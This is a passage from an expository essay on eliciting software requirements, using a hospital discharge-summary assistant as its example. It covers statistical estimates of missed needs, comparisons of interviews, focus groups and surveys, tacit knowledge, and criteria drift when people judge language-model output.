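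They applied the same kind of model to the analysts. Under that model, two analysts would find about 78 percent of the needs in the transcripts, three about 89 percent and seven about 99 percent. A company with thirty interviews and one average analyst would therefore record about 119 needs, fewer than half of the estimated 245. A second analyst would help much more than another ten interviews. This is a reason for the hospital to have two people take notes separately and compare them afterwards, since a workshop with a single note-taker may lose nearly as much information as a project with too few interviews.

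A language model could be one of the readers. Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser (2025) report in *Can Large Language Models Extract Customer Needs as well as Professional Analysts?* that a model further trained for the task covered customer needs more completely, while the same kind of model without that training was not accurate or specific enough. Newer models may do better without the extra training.

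### When to stop asking

Interviews are expensive mainly because of the time it takes to analyse them. One large company told Griffin and Hauser that thirty interviews cost it $10,000 to $20,000 in direct expenses and took more than 250 hours of its team's time. A team therefore needs a way to decide when another interview is not worth doing.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, predicts how many new items one more interview would add by dividing the number of items that only one person has mentioned by the number of people asked. In the thirty food-carrier interviews, 38 needs were mentioned by only one customer. If the interviews are put in random order, each of those needs has a one in thirty chance of being in the last interview, where it would be new to the list. The last interview therefore adds 38/30, or about 1.3, new needs on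 average, and the next one would probably add about as many or slightly fewer.

Suppose the hospital's ten participants each write a list before the workshop, and the lists contain 45 different requirements, 20 of which appear on only one list. An eleventh person would probably add about two new requirements (20 divided by 10), so it is worth continuing. After another ten people, the total is 55 and only eight requirements appear on a single list. The next person would add about 0.4 of a requirement (8 divided by 20). The team could stop there if it had agreed beforehand to do so once another person was likely to add less than half a requirement.

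The statistician Anne Chao devised a related formula for the number of species that a survey of wildlife has missed. If n people have made lists, f₁ items are on one list and f₂ are on two, the number missing is at least about

(n − 1)/n × f₁²/(2f₂)

For the first ten lists, the formula gives at least 0.9 × 400/24, or 15, missing requirements. The hospital had therefore recorded at most about 75 percent of the requirements (45 of 60). For the food carriers, the formula gives at least 16 missing needs, which is consistent with the Beta model's estimate of 25.

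The count only works if people make their lists separately. In a discussion, people have little reason to repeat a point that someone else has just made, so an item that only one person mentioned may be one that everybody had in mind. The team also has to count before merging any items. If the facilitator has already filed the night nurse's warning about paper charts under "accurate list of medicines", the warning no longer counts as a single mention, and coverage looks better than it is. Finally, the estimate gives the expected number of new requirements from the next person but not their importance, and one of them could prevent a death.

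### Which technique collects the most?

*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) compared interviews, focus groups and an online survey at a large German IT consultancy. Participants used personnel software and described what they wanted it to explain. Klünder first asked for these needs without prompting, then showed participants a checklist of categories and asked again.

| | Interviews | Focus group | Survey |
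|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 | 6 | 188 |
| Different needs, unprompted | 96 | 19 | 327 |
| Per participant | 10.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Per person-hour | 12.7 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| Different needs after the checklist | 133 | 27 | 364 |

Another nine interviewees and another group of six saw the checklist from the start. The interviewees produced 105 needs and the group produced 23, so it seems better to let people speak freely first.

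Klünder concludes that interviews are the most efficient method and that a survey collects the most needs in total. The evidence that interviews are more efficient than the survey is weaker than it looks, because the most obvious needs come up early and later participants increasingly repeat them. Nine interviews would therefore tend to yield more needs per person-hour than 188 survey responses even if the two methods were equally efficient. Sample size doesn't explain the group's low rate, since the group was even smaller but produced fewer than half as many needs per person-hour as the interviews. The group did collect needs faster per minute, with 19 in 12.5 minutes, against about 11 in an average interview of just under 11 minutes. Like Griffin and Hauser's results, this suggests that groups are inefficient mainly because several people have to spend time listening.

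The methods also found different needs. After the checklist, interviews had produced 133 needs and the survey 364, but only about 25 appeared in both. Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what fraction of a second catch is marked. If the two catches are independent, the total is roughly the size of the first times the size of the second, divided by the number of fish in both. This method, called capture–recapture, gives 133 × 364/25, or about 1,900 needs, whereas all three of Klünder's methods together found about 490.

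The figure of 1,900 is probably too high. If interviews and surveys bring out different kinds of need, the overlap will be small even when few needs are missing, and the interviews did produce a larger share of needs about the software's subject matter. One engineer decided which needs counted as the same, getting a second opinion only in doubtful cases, and a stricter or looser reading would change the overlap. Still, the small overlap is good evidence that no single method came close to finding everything. A hospital could make the same comparison with two separate groups of ward staff, or with two people's written criteria for judging a draft.

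Klünder ran no significance tests and studied only one company. Two focus groups met in person, while everyone else took part online. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* that the study also left out observation. The result therefore ranks three ways of asking people, but doesn't show whether watching them work would have found more.

Older comparisons favour interviews too. In their systematic review *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (2006), Davis, Dieste and colleagues found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques, and that card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to be less effective. They call these findings preliminary because hardly anyone had repeated the underlying studies. In *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation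 Techniques*, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos added 13 studies and reached the same view of interviews, but they note that more specialised techniques, such as laddering, can sometimes be more efficient. In laddering, the analyst builds a hierarchy of concepts from the user's answers.

The evidence behind these reviews is thin. Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, started with 564 publications and found 30 usable studies. Those studies tested 43 techniques on 50 different measures and gave 100 results, an average of little more than two per technique. The experiments differed too much for a meta-analysis, which pools effect sizes, so the reviewers looked for similar experiments whose results agreed, a method close to counting votes. All 17 of their findings concerned interviews, laddering, sorting and protocol analysis,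 in which people think aloud as they work. None concerned facilitated workshops or observation in the workplace.

*Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, by Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, reports 12 quasi-experiments on whether more experienced analysts collect more. In them, 124 people conducted interviews, and the researchers scored the results against a list of correct items they had prepared. The problem was artificial, so the list was complete and nobody had to estimate what was missing. Experience made no difference when the subject was unfamiliar. When it was familiar, interviewing experience helped, but having more years in industry was associated with slightly worse results. In an earlier experiment they describe, novices who used structured interviews did better than experienced analysts who used unstructured ones. A hospital would therefore probably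 gain more from preparing good questions than from hiring a senior consultant.

Almost no evidence compares ways of eliciting requirements for AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers on building such systems. Only 26 dealt with requirements, while 215 dealt with testing. In one of the 26, a team interviewed six employees about a chatbot for personnel questions and held a two-day workshop with five AI experts. The team turned worries about unreliable answers into requirements, such as that the chatbot should cite its sources and decline to answer when it had none. Nobody measured how many of the employees' concerns the process had missed. Ge and colleagues conclude that systematic comparisons of elicitation procedures remain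 limited, and call for research on how well these methods cover stakeholders' needs and whether stakeholders agree on the result.

### Needs that nobody mentions

All these estimates extrapolate from what people have said. In the Beta model, a need that no customer would ever mention has p = 0. A hundred such needs could exist without changing any figure in the study, including the counts of needs mentioned by one customer (38) and by two (43). The formula approaches 100 percent as the number of interviews grows because it includes only needs that somebody would eventually mention. Needs with a very small p are almost as hard to detect. If one customer in a thousand would mention a need, thirty interviews have a 3 percent chance of finding it.

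Griffin and Hauser knew that needs customers don't mention could matter commercially. They describe "exciting" needs, which few customers mention because they don't think anyone could meet them. Once someone points out such a need, most customers agree that it matters. Kao met one with a concentrated laundry detergent that took up much less space, and the detergent and its imitators won a large share of the Japanese market.

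People could have stated many of these needs if somebody had asked. In Klünder's interviews, nobody mentioned security or privacy until the checklist appeared, and then three such needs came up. How likely a need is to be mentioned therefore depends on the question as well as the person. At the hospital, staff might not list the rule that a doctor breaks the news of a suspected cancer in person, but they would confirm it at once if the facilitator raised it. The rule counts towards coverage because they could have stated it, yet an estimate based on their unprompted lists would leave it out. This is another reason why the 75 percent from Chao's formula is an upper limit.

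Qualitative researchers often stop interviewing at "saturation", the point at which further interviews add nothing new. Saturation is a sensible reason to stop asking the same kind of people the same questions, but it is not evidence that the list of requirements is complete. A team could interview thirty day-shift staff about discharge summaries, hear nothing new in the last ten interviews, and still not know about the paper charts that the night shift uses once a month.

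The model also assumes that customers are more or less interchangeable. Griffin and Hauser studied one segment of the market at a time, and expected companies to repeat the interviews for each segment. A hospital often invites different groups because they differ. Suppose no day nurse would mention the paper charts, but each night nurse has a 50 percent chance of doing so. Thirty interviews with day nurses would miss the problem, while three with night nurses would have an 87.5 percent chance of finding it.

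The hospital's ten participants include two ward doctors, two family doctors and one person from each of six other groups. On the food-carrier curve, one person mentions 16 percent of what their group could say and two people mention 28 percent. Coverage would be better where groups share concerns, but one representative per group is a very small sample for knowledge that only that group has. It makes sense to calculate the Good–Turing figure separately for each group and hold the next interviews with the group where it is highest.

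No calculation can estimate what a group would have said if nobody thought to include it. The Dutch police project interviewed no suspects or defence lawyers, so we can't tell from its 23 initial requirements what they would have added. Surveys can reach more people, but not everyone answers. Of the 895 people who started Klünder's survey, 277 finished it and 188 gave usable answers. Written complaints and reviews are another source, since people write them without being asked. Timoshenko and Hauser (2018) found that what customers of oral care products wrote online was at least as valuable a source of needs as professional interviews. The hospital could use complaint letters, incident reports and the phone calls that nursing homes make when a summary is unclear. A team that reviewed a month of those calls might discover that nursing homes use the summaries, and could then invite someone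 who works in one to take part.

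## Why do people leave requirements unsaid?

Staff at the hospital could have supplied much of what was missing from the workshop's record. They stayed silent for several reasons, and a question that overcomes one reason may not overcome another.

People often leave a requirement unsaid because it seems too obvious to mention. Ward doctors don't list the rule that a doctor tells patients about a suspected cancer in person, because every colleague already follows it. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, point out that leaving things unsaid makes communication efficient, provided both sides know what they are leaving out. A developer may not know the doctors' rule, so the analyst needs to ask a question that prompts them to state it, such as "Could a patient read this before anyone has spoken to them?"

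A skill can be impossible to put into words. Suppose a senior ward doctor glances at a draft letter and says the patient will be back within a week. When the analyst asks how she can tell, she says the letter "reads wrong". The analyst can sit beside her as she reads twenty real drafts and write down what the doctor looks at. These notes give the developers some of the cues she uses, but they don't capture her judgement.

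Other norms go unsaid because each member of a group knows only part of them. When a test result is urgent, the hospital's ward doctors write "please chase" instead of "please follow up". The ward clerk telephones the family doctor's surgery about any letter that says "please chase", and the receptionist there puts any letter that comes with a call on top of the pile. The ward doctor doesn't know how the receptionist sorts letters, and the receptionist has never noticed the wording. If an AI assistant tidied "please chase" into "follow-up recommended", the clerk wouldn't call, the letter would lose its priority, and none of the three could have explained why. To find the norm, the analyst would have to follow one real letter from person to person, or have all three describe together what happened to it.

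People sometimes have a reason to keep quiet. The ward doctors are supposed to read every draft before they sign it, but at the end of a long shift some of them sign fifteen at once. Nobody will admit this in front of the medical director, so the specification relies on a check that often doesn't happen. Organisations can have such secrets too. Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, mention two consultants who struggled to promote schemes to help students at a large American university. They came to believe that the administration cared more about its faculty than its students, but that it couldn't say so because this contradicted the official mission. In such cases the analyst should talk to people alone, keep their names confidential, and ask what makes a check difficult instead of whether they do it.

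Finally, a requirement may go unsaid because nobody has thought of it, as with the temporary file that loses an unconscious patient's allergies. Goguen and Linde describe workers in an airline's operations room who wanted a space to work together and agreed to an extension to a long tabletop. Once they had it, they found its angle made it harder to look at documents together. The remedy is to give people something to react to before the system becomes expensive to change, such as a prototype, a worked scenario or a checklist from other projects.

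Writers on software often use the term "tacit knowledge" for most of these causes. In *tl;dr*, Kang and Shaw (2024) apply it to anything an engineer or stakeholder knows but has not documented. One of their examples is the Chernobyl disaster, where important details of the reactor's design did not properly reach the operators. But somebody could have written those details down, so a technique for capturing an expert's instincts would not have helped.

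### Polanyi's claim and Collins's three kinds

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose starting point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) is that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a friend's face out of a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi had earlier worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering, for a given lean, along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

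In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins separates tacit knowledge into three kinds. People could state relational tacit knowledge, but they don't, because they want to keep a secret, assume the listener already knows, or don't realise what the listener needs. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain. A scientist can describe how cyclists balance, and an engineer can build a machine that does it, but a person still has to learn by practice. Collective tacit knowledge is about how a community does things, such as how to cycle in a particular city's traffic. It depends on conventions that keep changing, and people can keep up with them only by taking part.

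Under this scheme, the rule about cancer and the unread drafts are relational tacit knowledge, the senior doctor's judgement is largely somatic, and "please chase" is collective. The temporary file problem is not tacit knowledge, because nobody knows about it.

Zappavigna (2007) objects that Polanyi's claim underrates language. She argues that people do articulate what they know, through grammatical patterns they use without noticing. If a nurse says, "Urgent letters get held back," an interviewer who listens for what the sentence leaves out can ask who holds them and how that person recognises an urgent one. Zappavigna only piloted this kind of interview method in her thesis, but her objection is a good reason not to give up as soon as an expert says that something is hard to explain.

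### The known/unknown grid

Gervasi and colleagues describe a piece of knowledge by four properties. It is expressible if the person who has it can put it into words, and articulated if they have done so. It is accessible to someone if they can use it in reasoning, acting or deciding, and relevant if it matters to the project. The senior doctor's skill is accessible to her because she can act on it, even though she can't describe it.

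Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, use these properties to define tacit knowledge in a conversation between a customer and an analyst. In slightly simplified notation, a piece of knowledge k is tacit if

relevant(k) ∧ accessible(customer, k) ∧ ¬expressible(customer, k) ∧ articulated(customer, j) ∧ ¬accessible(analyst, k)

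where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The customer can't properly express k at that point in the interview, but says something related, j. The senior doctor's "reads wrong" is a j. It tells the analyst very little, but it does tell them that there is something to ask about.

The same properties form a grid of what each side knows. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In *Unknown knowns*, Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011) drew attention to the combination he had missed. Definitions vary slightly, so the table follows Ferrari and colleagues.

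| | Staff | Analyst | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Know it and have said it | Has understood it | Drafts must list stopped medicines |
| Known unknown | Know it but haven't said it | Knows or suspects that they know | How doctors check a draft |
| Unknown known | Know it, if only in practice | Doesn't suspect it | The rule about cancer |
| Unknown unknown | Don't know it | Doesn't know it | The temporary file |

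The rule about cancer, the senior doctor's judgement and the unread drafts all start as unknown knowns, but a good question affects each differently. The rule becomes a known known as soon as the analyst thinks to ask. The judgement becomes a known unknown and may stay one, because the team can learn that it exists without being able to write it down. The unread drafts become a known unknown when the analyst notices fifteen signatures in the same minute, and remain one until somebody feels safe enough to explain. With "Please chase", each person's part is an unknown known, but the rule as a whole is close to an unknown unknown.

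### Can people describe their own practice?

Most people are bad at explaining how they tie their shoelaces. Goguen and Linde say this is because people learn the skill by being shown. A sailor may do better, because sailors have words for knots. People's accounts of how they weave a basket or write a program likewise have no simple relation to what an observer sees them do. Social scientists call this the say-do problem. Goguen and Linde advise analysts not to ask people to describe activities they don't normally describe, or at least not to believe the answers. They also claim that participants in joint application design workshops "will certainly be unable to articulate tacit knowledge".

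The word "certainly" is too strong, even by their own reasoning. If people give reliable answers about activities they normally talk about, then hospital staff should be fairly good at describing discharge, which they discuss at every shift handover and explain to every new doctor. They should be worse at describing how they skim a letter.

Psychological experiments also give reason to doubt confident answers. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson described asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied it had mattered. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, for which the expected answer was Tide. Across eight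 such cues, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said their mothers used Tide, or they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason often choose a plausible cause instead of remembering the real one. As evidence, they note that people who had only read descriptions of several experiments predicted much the same influences that the participants reported. They add a converse to Polanyi's claim, that "we sometimes tell more than we can know".

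They also admit weaknesses in the evidence. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In the detergent experiment, about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it without the cue, so a student who gave his mother as the reason may have been right. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

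Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that inaccurate reports come from asking for information that people never paid attention to. People can report what they are attending to, and can often recall it soon afterwards if the question is specific. If they never attended to something, they have nothing to remember, so they infer. In some of the experiments cited as evidence, students learned lists of word pairs, and earlier lists could provide linking words that helped with a later one. Informal questioning afterwards had suggested that students were unaware of these links. When Dean and Martin asked in 1966 what came to mind at each word, a majority reported using at least one link. After ten extra rounds of practice, students reported significantly fewer links. So when experts are interviewed, the most practised may have the least to report.

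Ericsson and Simon also mention a boy who could predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. He said he didn't know how the winning patterns differed, and when the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the actual signals. An analyst who won't accept "I don't know" from a stakeholder could likewise get an invented rule and write it into a specification.

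Both sides accept that people infer when they cannot remember, so how far an analyst can trust an answer depends largely on the question. A nurse who says that she phones the nursing home only has to remember doing it, and experiments on hidden influences give little reason to doubt her. A senior doctor who explains why she prefers one draft to another is more like the shoppers with the stockings. She may say that she chose it for its accuracy when its length swayed her, or she may leave out part of her judgement. Researchers have begun to measure how much people leave out, which they call the articulability gap.

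Asking people to think aloud as they work avoids the problem of memory, but Goguen and Linde distrust this too, because people shape what they say for a listener. They quote a student who said "excuse me, excuse me" while supposedly voicing his thoughts on a logic problem. They also make a weaker objection, that the method must be flawed because researchers used it to support the General Problem Solver, an early AI program that turned out to be a poor model of human thinking. But by their own account, the program's designers started from prior principles and not from think-aloud reports, so its failure is little evidence against the reports.

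### What the ship surveyors had not said

Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, studied expert ship surveyors whose employer, DNV, had already consulted them at length. DNV inspects ships and issues the certificates that ships need to get insurance and sail in international waters. Its roughly 1,000 surveyors use an application to plan inspections, record faults and look up a ship's history. To replace the 2004 version, the developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, then ran tests by video with the same group every two or three months.

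Over nine months, the researchers interviewed four developers, two managers and three surveyors. They also shadowed seven surveyors for more than 80 hours, crawling through storage tanks and climbing crane towers. They then presented their findings to surveyors and managers, who broadly confirmed them.

Within minutes of boarding a ship, one surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for explosive surroundings, though no checklist had told him to. He went on to find many other faults. He described his decision as a gut feeling that comes only with years of experience. Surveyors notice small signs, such as how fresh the paint is, how tidy the deck is and whether the crew are stressed. They had tried to explain this in interviews, but the researchers did not properly understand it until they went on board themselves.

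Surveyors also spent a lot of time getting on good terms with the captain and crew, often over coffee, because a helpful crew opens hatches and pauses maintenance work. They planned the day together around drawings and checklists, on paper or on the surveyor's laptop. The developers didn't know that their software played a part in these meetings, because the surveyors thought the meetings were irrelevant to developers.

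Two features failed because they didn't fit the work. DNV had added a chat function to capture how surveyors solved problems, but surveyors used it for simple questions and phoned colleagues about difficult ones. Surveyors were also supposed to record faults in the application as they went, but they had only short, unpredictable breaks, for example while a crew measured the gas in a tank. The application took too many taps, so they took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead.

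Sporsem and colleagues class the problem with the breaks as an unknown unknown, because surveyors hadn't recognised it as a requirement. But surveyors adapted to those breaks every day, so it fits better as an unknown known, something they acted on without thinking to mention. Only the gut feeling is clearly a skill that is hard to put into words, and even there several cues could be named. Surveyors could have described the coffee and the phone calls if they had seen a reason to. A question such as "What did you do in your first half-hour on the last ship?" might have brought up both.

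The study can't show whether it would have, because the researchers did not count the requirements each method found and interviewed only three surveyors. DNV also helped fund the work. Still, after 50 surveyors had met for three days, the developers were so unsure of how the work looked in practice that they had been asking to visit a ship.

### Questions that recover part of it

The most useful change is to ask about a recent case instead of general practice. Someone asked "What do you check before a patient goes home?" will probably give the official list. "Tell me about the last summary you sent back" prompts them to describe a real patient and a real reason, and on Ericsson and Simon's account they then have something specific to retrieve from memory. At DNV, surveyors gave simplified descriptions of their work in interviews but explained it more fully when they could refer to a situation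 they had just been in.

An analyst can also act as an apprentice and say, "I'll write this summary. Stop me when I go wrong." The doctor only has to notice mistakes, rather than come up with general rules. If she says, "Don't write that, his daughter opens his post," the analyst learns a norm that no list would have included.

Misunderstandings also offer evidence about unsaid requirements. Ferrari and colleagues simulated 34 interviews in which one analyst questioned 18 people about software they would like to have. Eleven were experts in fields such as art history and medicine, and seven were software engineers. The analyst noted 232 remarks as ambiguous. Ferrari and colleagues describe understanding a remark as two steps: giving it a meaning, then checking whether that meaning fits what the analyst already believes about the project. If either step fails, the analyst notices and can ask.

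The first step failed when an art historian mentioned the "connoisseurship method" of attributing paintings, which the analyst had never heard of. The second step failed when a physician who wanted software to reduce unnecessary referrals to skin specialists later complained about a different problem, that general practitioners prescribed antihistamines when they should have prescribed antibiotics. When the analyst pointed this out, the physician hesitated for ten seconds and then changed the main objective to helping doctors recognise conditions that could be severe.

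Misunderstandings are dangerous when they pass both steps. If a kidney specialist says a drug was "stopped" and the developer takes this to mean "for good", that reading fits everything the developer believes, so nobody asks about it. One defence is for the analyst to restate each requirement as a specific case, such as "So in March the family doctor should still not prescribe it?"

Ferrari and colleagues judged that 91 percent of the ambiguities in interviews with software engineers, and 96 percent of those with the other experts, led to new knowledge. They warn that these figures do not validate their idea, because they classified their own interviews. The figures also exclude misunderstandings that never came to light, so they don't show how much tacit knowledge the method recovers.

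Scenarios help with matters nobody has considered, because they make people work through a situation step by step. The facilitator might ask what happens when a patient arrives unconscious and without papers, and who does what until the summary goes out. A records clerk may then mention the temporary file, and a doctor may realise how it affects the allergy list, a problem neither would have thought of alone.

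A checklist can have a similar effect. In *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) took three people who had built an app that reminds people with type 2 diabetes to move through a catalogue of requirements for AI. Most of the human-centred matters in the catalogue had not come up when the team developed the first version. In the sessions, the team decided that reminding someone who is already walking was a worse error than failing to remind someone who is sitting, because false reminders would put people off the app. But no patients took part, and the researchers were testing their own catalogue. They also note that some requirements for AI become known only after a team has trained the model and seen what it does.

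Newcomers still notice things that their colleagues find too obvious to mention. An analyst can ask a nurse in her second week what has surprised her. She may say that the clerk phones about some letters and not others, and that nobody could tell her why. The question takes almost no time, but it only uncovers practices that differ from those at her last workplace. If staff at every hospital she has worked in break bad news in person, that rule won't have surprised her.

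### When a language model asks the questions

Interviews take time, so researchers have tried handing them to language models. Breaux and Singhal (2026) review this work in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*. In one evaluation, AI agents interviewed other AI agents playing stakeholders and made mistakes similar to those of human interviewers. Other projects suggest follow-up questions to a human interviewer during the conversation, rate the quality of interview scripts, or score the resulting requirements for correctness, completeness and relevance.

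Simulated stakeholders are a poor test of whether an interviewer can uncover what people leave unsaid. Everything they can reveal comes from their instructions or training data, so somebody has already put it into words. A simulated stakeholder can play an employee who is afraid of blame, but it has no knowledge from years of practice that it struggles to describe. Testing interviewers this way therefore gives some evidence about their technique, but very little about whether they can elicit tacit knowledge.

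Breaux and Singhal argue that language models will probably do badly on needs that people never speak or write down, and may make up answers about them. Models answer questions less accurately when few documents in their training data deal with the subject, and unstated needs are unlikely to appear in that data.

This is inferred rather than measured, and it applies more to answering questions than to asking them. An interviewer can ask what happens when the computers are down without knowing about the paper charts. Some norms that seem too obvious to mention on a ward also appear in print. Medical textbooks discuss how to break bad news, so a model might well raise the rule about cancer, but no textbook explains what "please chase" means at one hospital. A reasonable guess is that models will be better at asking about the norms of a profession than about those of a particular workplace.

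A model's wide reading may even be a handicap. Ferrari's analyst learned how the art historian worked because he had to ask what "connoisseurship" meant. A model that recognises the word may assume the textbook meaning and move on. Staff may also explain less if they have to type their answers. The surveyors at DNV preferred the phone for difficult problems because they found it quicker and less open to misunderstanding. On the other hand, a model could interview every night nurse separately during the night shift, which no hospital could afford to have an analyst do.

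A better trial would use a workplace that researchers have already observed closely. A model and a human analyst would each interview the staff, and the researchers would count how many of the known local norms each interviewer elicited.

### Where better questions stop helping

Better questions can uncover most of the requirements that people leave unsaid because they seem obvious. Staff know the answers and have no reason to withhold them. The main limit is that the analyst has to ask about the right part of the work, which recent incidents, newcomers and misunderstandings all help to identify.

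When people stay silent because of a workaround or a fear of blame, the wording of the question matters less than what happens after they answer. Ward doctors will admit that they sign drafts unread if they trust the hospital to respond by changing the workload or the check. If the first doctor to admit it is reprimanded, no interviewing technique will persuade others to do the same, and only the medical director can remove this cause of silence.

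An analyst can work out much of a group norm by interviewing everyone along the chain. But the result describes the norm at the time of the interviews, and nobody will tell the developers when it changes. If a new clerk stops phoning about letters that say "please chase", the specification will still include the phrase even though it no longer has any effect.

Interviewers cannot get a full set of written rules for a skill by asking questions, and if they press for one, people may invent a rule. They can still learn that the skill exists and when people use it, which is often enough to protect it. The hospital can require that a senior doctor sees the draft letter for every frail patient before it goes out, without knowing why a letter "reads wrong".

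Scenarios and checklists can help find requirements that nobody has thought of yet, but only those that someone can imagine or has encountered before. For example, a facilitator has to think of an unconscious patient before asking about one.

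## Can people state their criteria before they have seen the system's output?

A good interviewer can bring out much of what hospital staff know about their own work. But the hospital also needs to know how staff would judge letters written by a machine, and none of them has read one yet. They will think of some criteria immediately, such as that every stopped medicine must be listed. They may think of others only when a draft contains a kind of mistake they have never seen in a colleague's letter.

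### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way people's criteria change as they judge actual outputs. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's output automatically. A model suggests criteria, the developer edits them, and the tool writes several possible checks for each one, some as code and some as instructions to another model. Meanwhile the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

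Nine people who had built products on language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each one in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first marked down an output if anything the model picked out was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the things it picked out be proper nouns.

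Seeing how the model handled hashtags revealed an ambiguity in the rule against them. If a tweet mentioned "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave out Nike, while another accepted the name without the # sign. EvalGen gave both participants the same check, which looked for the # sign, so it matched only the second participant's interpretation.

Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22 because people need criteria to judge outputs but work out their criteria by judging outputs. Several participants changed earlier marks. One gave two outputs a bad mark only to be consistent with previous marks. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

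Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, noting that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they find new mistakes in students' work. But the study's participants were software developers judging tweet descriptions that nobody was going to use. A pharmacist who has corrected discharge summaries for ten years would probably start with firmer criteria.

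### Discovering a criterion or fitting it to the output

The participants may have changed "all" to "most" because they realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. A pharmacist at the hospital might insist that every new medicine be listed with a dose, read twenty drafts, three of which omit a dose, and begin to think that "nearly every" is good enough. She would then be basing her criterion on the system's performance instead of on what patients need.

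Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked people for their criteria before and after showing them output. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from such professionals. For each of three requests to an AI system, such as one for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then spent about fifteen minutes reading three models' answers and revising or adding to their list. Five language models also wrote criteria at both stages.

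The experts could state many criteria before seeing any answers. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre, and teachers named the methods a hint should suggest. But after seeing the answers, both experts and lay users wrote or revised about as many criteria as they had written before. The dietitians averaged about 22 criteria each before and 26 after, and the topics the criteria covered changed.

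| Dietitians' criteria about | Average before | Average new or revised after |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Follow-up questions to the user | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Wording that people can understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |

Some of the later criteria look like discoveries. After a model recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added that an answer should not include them. She had already ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, but she could hardly have listed every diet a model might suggest. Other criteria look more like they were fitted to the output. After one answer began by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian wrote that an answer should say right away whether a product is an ideal choice. She may have recognised something she had always wanted, or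 just liked the answer in front of her.

Szymanski and colleagues themselves ask how much of what they observed was genuine drift and how much was something like overfitting, where a machine-learning model learns the quirks of its training data. They can't tell from their study, because all participants saw the same answers and nobody spent the extra fifteen minutes thinking without any answers to read.

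A better experiment would divide hospital staff at random into three groups, all of whom would first write criteria from the task alone. One group would then read drafts with the stopped medicines listed at the top, another would read the same drafts with that list at the end, and the third would spend the same time rethinking their criteria with nothing to read. If each of the first two groups wanted the list where they had seen it, they would be fitting their criteria to the drafts. If both wanted it at the top, they would probably have discovered a real preference, and if the third group wanted this too, people would only have needed more time to think. To test whether people lower their standards, the researchers could also give some staff drafts with missing doses and others drafts with none missing, then compare how strict they were about doses in new letters.

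Until someone runs such an experiment, it makes sense to collect criteria at both stages. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write theirs before seeing any output and, if there is money for it, return to review outputs for errors and gaps. The hospital could keep a dated copy of the first list and note which draft prompted each later change. Additions are fairly safe to accept. A change that relaxes a criterion should need the agreement of someone who hasn't read the drafts, because that person won't have got used to the drafts' faults.

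### Criteria from the differences between attempts

People often notice what they care about when two outputs differ, and a model can identify some of these criteria for them. The models in Szymanski's study did this badly, because their later criteria mostly described what the answers already contained and did not address what was missing or wrong. But the study used 2024 models with minimal instructions.

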